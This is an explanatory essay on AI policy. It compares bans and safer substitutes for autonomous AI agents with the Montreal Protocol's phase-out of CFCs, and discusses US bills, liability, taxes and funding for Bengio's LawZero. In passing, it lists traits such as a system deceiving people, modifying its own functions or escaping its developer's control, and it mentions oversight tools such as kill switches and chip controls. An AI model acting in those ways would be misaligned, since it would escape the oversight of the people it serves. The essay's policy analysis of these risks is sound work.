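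Now someone offers this government a safer AI product worth 10 units. If the government can have both the product and the dangerous system, the offer changes nothing, because it gets the 10 units either way. If it must give up the dangerous system to get the product, the total loss from building rises to 30 units, and the threshold rises to 30 percent. This is why the exchange in Atoms for Peace mattered. A benefit without conditions gives a frightened government no reason to hold back, and even a conditional one won't persuade a government that is nearly sure its rival is building.

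A product that protects against the rival's system can do more to reduce the motive to build a dangerous system. If better security software cut the loss from 100 units to 50, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40 percent, even without conditions. Repairing security flaws in power stations and hospitals is therefore one of the few safer uses of AI that directly reduce that motive. It works best against cyberweapons, because the repairs last. Nobody has a comparable defence against a rival's superintelligence. A government that fears one will want to know whether the rival has stopped building it, and it can't learn that from any product.

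## Combining substitutes with bans

A government that fears a rival's AI needs an agreement it can verify, and its companies need a substitute for the AI that the agreement bans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a verifiable agreement with substitutes. It ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it relied on substitutes at every stage.

### The Montreal Protocol

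The most important of those chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, had begun as a safer substitute. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if a pipe leaked. Around 1928, chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone.

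Whether the ban or the substitute came first depended on the product. Makers of spray cans could already use other gases or a simple pump, so the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 at little cost. For refrigerators and air conditioners, chemists knew of promising compounds, but nobody sold them in quantity. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for replacements around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. The replacements would have cost several times as much, and customers had no reason to pay extra. The industry argued that it was too early for a law because there were no good substitutes, though the lack of a law was part of the reason there were none.

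The treaty dealt with this by setting a partial limit. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, which guaranteed a market for replacements. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. As replacements arrived, governments tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and got money from a common fund to help them switch. Asthma inhalers were exempt until manufacturers could make them without CFCs.

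Many of the first replacements were HCFCs, which still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. The most common one destroys about a twentieth as much ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs, the same ratio assumed earlier for the restricted programming system. That makes it a very good substitute, but demand for air conditioning was growing quickly, and the damage would eventually have added up. Governments called HCFCs "transitional" in 1990 and agreed on a binding end date in 1992. Their successors, HFCs, don't harm ozone but do trap heat, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut them by 80 to 85 percent over about three decades.

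HCFCs were worthwhile because they let the world give up CFCs years earlier than it otherwise could have. Governments kept them from becoming permanent, as natural gas might in electricity, by setting an end date while manufacturers were still deciding what to build.

Some of the trade continued illegally. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating because the damage depends on the total amount released, and inspectors could find the cheating by sampling the air. A single secret AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it would release nothing for inspectors to sample.

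DuPont also had less to lose than an AI company would. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could sell the replacements to the same customers. A company whose main product is autonomous agents would give up most of its business.

### How each makes the other easier

A ban can create customers for a substitute, as it did for DuPont's new refrigerants. A substitute can also make a ban easier to enforce. Suppose 100 companies want to run a banned AI agent and inspectors can investigate ten companies a year. If all 100 break the law, each has a 10 percent chance of being investigated. If a lawful substitute satisfies 80 of them, that chance rises to 50 percent for each of the other 20, with no increase in the number of inspectors.

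Those 20 will probably be the most determined and better than average at hiding. A 50 percent chance of being caught is a strong deterrent to a company that wants cheaper programming, but it isn't good enough against a project that could end in catastrophe.

A ban can also come too early. Israel stopped insurers from paying for bought kidneys several years before volunteer donors made up the loss, and its waiting list grew in between. If an AI product is banned before its substitute is ready, customers will look for an open-weight model or a foreign supplier, and some may not come back when the substitute arrives.

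### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre's three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence describe what a supplier might remove from a system. He also wants the law to treat systems differently according to how many of the three they have. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. The prohibited category, which he wants defined as crisply as possible, is mainly a runaway to superintelligence. Powerful general systems that already exist belong in the managed category, which will have many grey areas and therefore needs strong institutions. He wants lighter rules for tools and wants society to put its effort into improving them.

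Aguirre thinks prohibitions have to be international, because a developer can get around a local one by moving. He would enforce them mainly through AI chips, which are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software. Similar features in AI chips could restrict where a chip works and which other chips it connects to, or make it stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renews its permission.

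These controls are better suited to enforcing the prohibition than the line between tools and agents. A chip can count operations, but it can't easily detect whether they produce advice for an engineer or instructions that another program will carry out. The controls would also work only on chips that have the necessary features, so owners of older chips could keep running whatever they liked. And a government that dislikes depending on a foreign chatbot will object even more to a foreign-controlled off switch in its data centres.

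### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, or that could destroy humanity or strip it of power. It would also temporarily halt development of "advanced" AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, "advanced" means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many.

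The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

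That summary, from September 3, had defined superintelligence more broadly, to include systems that merely "match" human performance across many tasks. The later definition leaves more room for useful products, and Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The pause probably wouldn't apply to a small program for reading medical scans, for instance, and it wouldn't apply to AlphaFold, which took far less than 10^25 operations to train.

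But the bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to hack into computers, deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors say today's models can already hack computers and automate AI research, so if they are right, the bill would ban products that people use now.

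This is a serious problem for substitution because the overnight programming system and the version that waits for an engineer could run on the same model. If the ban depends on what the model is capable of, the safer product may be as illegal as the dangerous one, despite its approval step. Even Scientist AI could fall under the ban if it became good enough to speed up AI research, which is one of the uses Bengio's team proposed for it. A company could argue that the "system" includes its restrictions and so lacks the forbidden capacity. But losing that argument could mean prison, and according to Reason the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

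The sponsors could fix much of this if they judged some traits by what a system can do in use, with its restrictions in place, and kept the stricter test for traits that are dangerous wherever they exist. The ability to design a virus is a reasonable candidate for the stricter test, because a thief who took the model could remove any restriction. The British bill that Perrigo reported in September also targets superintelligent AI, and anyone drafting such a law must also choose between banning an ability and banning a use of it.

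Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. Such a narrow ban would leave far more of the market to substitutes. It would still need a good definition of recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses once without defining.

### A pause or a permanent ban

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, objected on September 3 that he could accept a temporary pause but not a permanent ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which is also concerned about AI, credited Sanders and Casar with raising the issue but wanted "a more measured approach". However, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

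Marcus's distinction matters for substitutes as well as for superintelligence. DuPont resumed its search when it expected a lasting law, and an investor deciding whether to spend five years on a safer kind of AI would also want to know that the ban will last. During a short pause, a company might just keep its engineers busy and prepare to resume. But if somebody learned to control superintelligence, a permanent ban could remain in force after it was no longer needed. Congress can repeal a law, but not easily, and the companies able to show that the danger had passed would have been barred from studying it for years.

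The October 2025 statement that Bengio signed is a compromise between the two, since its ban would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. A ban with conditions but no expiry date gives investors in substitutes most of the certainty of a permanent one. It is hard to decide who should judge whether the conditions have been met, because the companies with the most evidence also have the most to gain from lifting the ban.

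### Three bills that would regulate AI without banning it

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other substantial proposals that Congress had by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
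|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and government can block them |
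| Limits on how fast AI improves | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can require them |

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation praised that version, which would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. The December version does not override stronger state laws, and no Republican has formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

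All three bills would mainly reduce the harm from products that stay on the market. They could also block a risky approach to AI, but only one model at a time. None makes it easier to bring a tool to market than an agent, so a company that removed autonomy from its product might face the same tests as a rival that didn't.

SAFE AI comes closest to helping substitutes. It would let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. The oversight requirement could also fix the main commercial weakness of the approval step, that a competitor can work faster by dropping it. If every developer in the country had to keep an engineer in the loop, none could gain an advantage over domestic competitors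 by removing one.

SAFE AI's weakness is its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. In less time, the best AI agents went from failing nearly every project in a test of freelance work to completing about two in five. By the time the rules applied, many customers might have reorganised their work around agents that the rules were meant to restrain.

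Two other 2026 bills show how much the choice of target matters. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This would make lawful products safer without favouring tools. Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety laws. That might slow dangerous projects, but safer products need data centres too, so the moratorium would not move customers towards them.

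### Paying for a better substitute

In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory (LawZero, 2026). Public funding increases displacement if it makes the substitute good enough to win customers who now prefer something riskier. It also suits a non-profit, which can spend the money on safety without using later profits to build dangerous systems. The two governments may also find it easier to trust a system they helped pay for than one they rent from an American company.

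The sum is several times what LawZero had raised by the spring, but less than a thousandth of what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It can pay for a convincing demonstration, though probably not for a rival to the leading models. It could also fund a good monitor for other companies' agents, which would make those agents safer but encourage people to use more of them. If the governments want a substitute, they should look at which products it replaces as well as how accurate it is.

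Governments can also help as customers. In 1993 President Clinton ordered American agencies to buy computers with a low-power standby mode, and manufacturers soon offered it to everyone, since making a separate line for the government wasn't worthwhile. An order to buy only AI systems with logs and approval steps could work the same way. It would raise displacement directly in government offices, and indirectly if suppliers then sold the same product to others. But standby mode cost manufacturers very little, whereas approval steps take up customers' time, so suppliers might sell a restricted version to the government and an unrestricted one to everyone else. Military agencies would probably get an exemption, and civil servants who found the approved system slow could use other AI systems on their phones.

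Buying a product only helps once it exists, so a government can instead promise to buy one that nobody has made yet, provided it passes a test. This is called an *advance purchase commitment*. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. The vaccines were already late in development, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build enough capacity to supply them.

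A commitment for safer AI would need to cover more risk. If a suitable system costs $200 million to develop and has a one in four chance of passing, the supplier needs a profit of at least $800 million from success, before development costs, to break even on average. The government has the advantage of paying nothing if everyone fails, but it has to write the test in advance. Suppliers could then design systems that pass the test without being safer in use, much as light cigarettes were designed around the testing machine. A better contract would withhold part of the money until auditors had observed customers using the system for a year and checked what they had stopped using.

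### Making the risky product more expensive

Lighter liability is a cheaper way for a government to favour audited systems. Suppose two suppliers each expect to pay $10 million a year for accidents. If a law protects the audited supplier from those claims, that supplier can charge less and win customers, which raises displacement. But it also no longer saves money by preventing accidents, so its product may become more harmful. To prevent this, the audit would have to require all the care that the fear of lawsuits had encouraged.

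It would be better to leave the audited supplier liable for its $10 million and make the other supplier pay $20 million for the same accidents. The difference in cost is still $10 million, but both suppliers have a reason to be careful. Aguirre proposes something like this, with the strictest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 review of another plan for regulating AI, notes that liability with no blanket protection is what would give the other duties consequences, but that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

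Liability fails for the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the last $4.5 trillion gives it no extra reason for caution. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover that much either. Courts also need to know whose system did the harm, and they are unlikely to find out when an anonymous user ran an open-weight model.

A government can tax a risky product before an accident happens. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990, at $1.37 a pound, and had raised the rate to $5.35 by 1995. Each chemical's tax depended on how much ozone it could destroy, and the main replacements were not taxed. The tax discouraged the use of CFCs and made the substitutes cheaper by comparison as the Montreal Protocol's deadline approached.

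Nobody has a comparable measure of the danger of an hour of AI use. Computing power is the easiest thing to tax, but the restricted programming system may use as much of it as the unrestricted one, and a Scientist AI that considers many theories before it answers might use more. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing can even raise total risk if developers respond by cutting safety work. A tax on agents that can spend money or change files without approval would target the danger better, provided that auditors could check those permissions. Such a tax could greatly reduce everyday use of these agents, but stopping a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions requires a prohibition.

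### Using a substitute to put off a ban

A company that wants to delay a ban can say a good substitute is nearly ready. Tobacco companies sold light cigarettes to worried smokers who might otherwise have quit, and an AI company could offer a few approval steps as proof that legislation is unnecessary. Supporters of a ban have good reason to distrust any plan that begins with years of product development.

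The Montreal Protocol suggests setting a ban's date first and granting exceptions where no substitute is ready, though that also has problems. Governments agreed to end most use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in industrial countries by 2005, with "critical use" exemptions for farmers who lacked a practical alternative. The 2005 exemption for American users allowed more than a third of the amount the country had used in 1991, and strawberry growers kept theirs for another decade. Use still fell, because the exemptions had to be renewed and got smaller. This would be a tolerable way to phase out AI agents that cause ordinary accidents, but an exemption for one company to keep working on superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the ban.

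### Whether the legal line would hold

Testing whether an AI product is a tool rather than an agent is much harder than testing whether a canister contains a CFC, because a customer can turn a tool into an agent by writing a short program or by approving everything it proposes without reading it. A law that requires "meaningful" human oversight will lead to arguments about how long an engineer must spend reviewing a repair for the oversight to count.

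Numerical limits are clearer but go out of date. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in three years, and soon afterwards a developer could build it without reaching the bill's threshold for advanced AI. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless systems.

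A list of permissions seems a more practical way to separate tools from agents than a definition of autonomy. An auditor can check whether a system can install software, move money, copy itself or start other agents without someone's approval. The list would miss some dangerous products, and companies would design around it. But where harm grows with use, a line that holds for most law-abiding firms is still useful, just as a speed limit is useful even though many drivers exceed it slightly. Superintelligence, by contrast, needs a ban on building it, enforced at the data centre, because no one can rely on customers to leave the approval step switched on.

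### Who writes the standard

DuPont's support made the ozone treaty much easier to pass, and some historians think the company backed regulation partly because it expected to profit from the replacements. Any such motive did little harm, because government scientists could measure whether the new chemicals destroyed ozone. With AI, the companies that would profit from a standard also know far more than the government about what their systems do.

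Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

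An evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, even if a bad report doesn't reduce this year's fee. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic replied to reporters that the draft reflects policies it has openly supported since June. Both claims can be true, since a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it finds acceptable.

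In a coalition letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for binding standards set by the government rather than companies, with mandatory independent audits. Governments can do this only if they have enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a rule requiring evaluation before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to evaluate. But it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are about five leading laboratories to cover.

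Incumbents could also benefit from a standard that is too demanding in the wrong places. Anthropic or OpenAI could manage a charter that takes many lawyers to obtain, but it might keep out a small supplier with a safer design. One remedy is to base the requirements on what a product is able and permitted to do, so that a system with no power to act faces fewer tests than an agent. That would reopen the argument about where to draw the line, but companies would at least have a reason to stay on the safer side of it.
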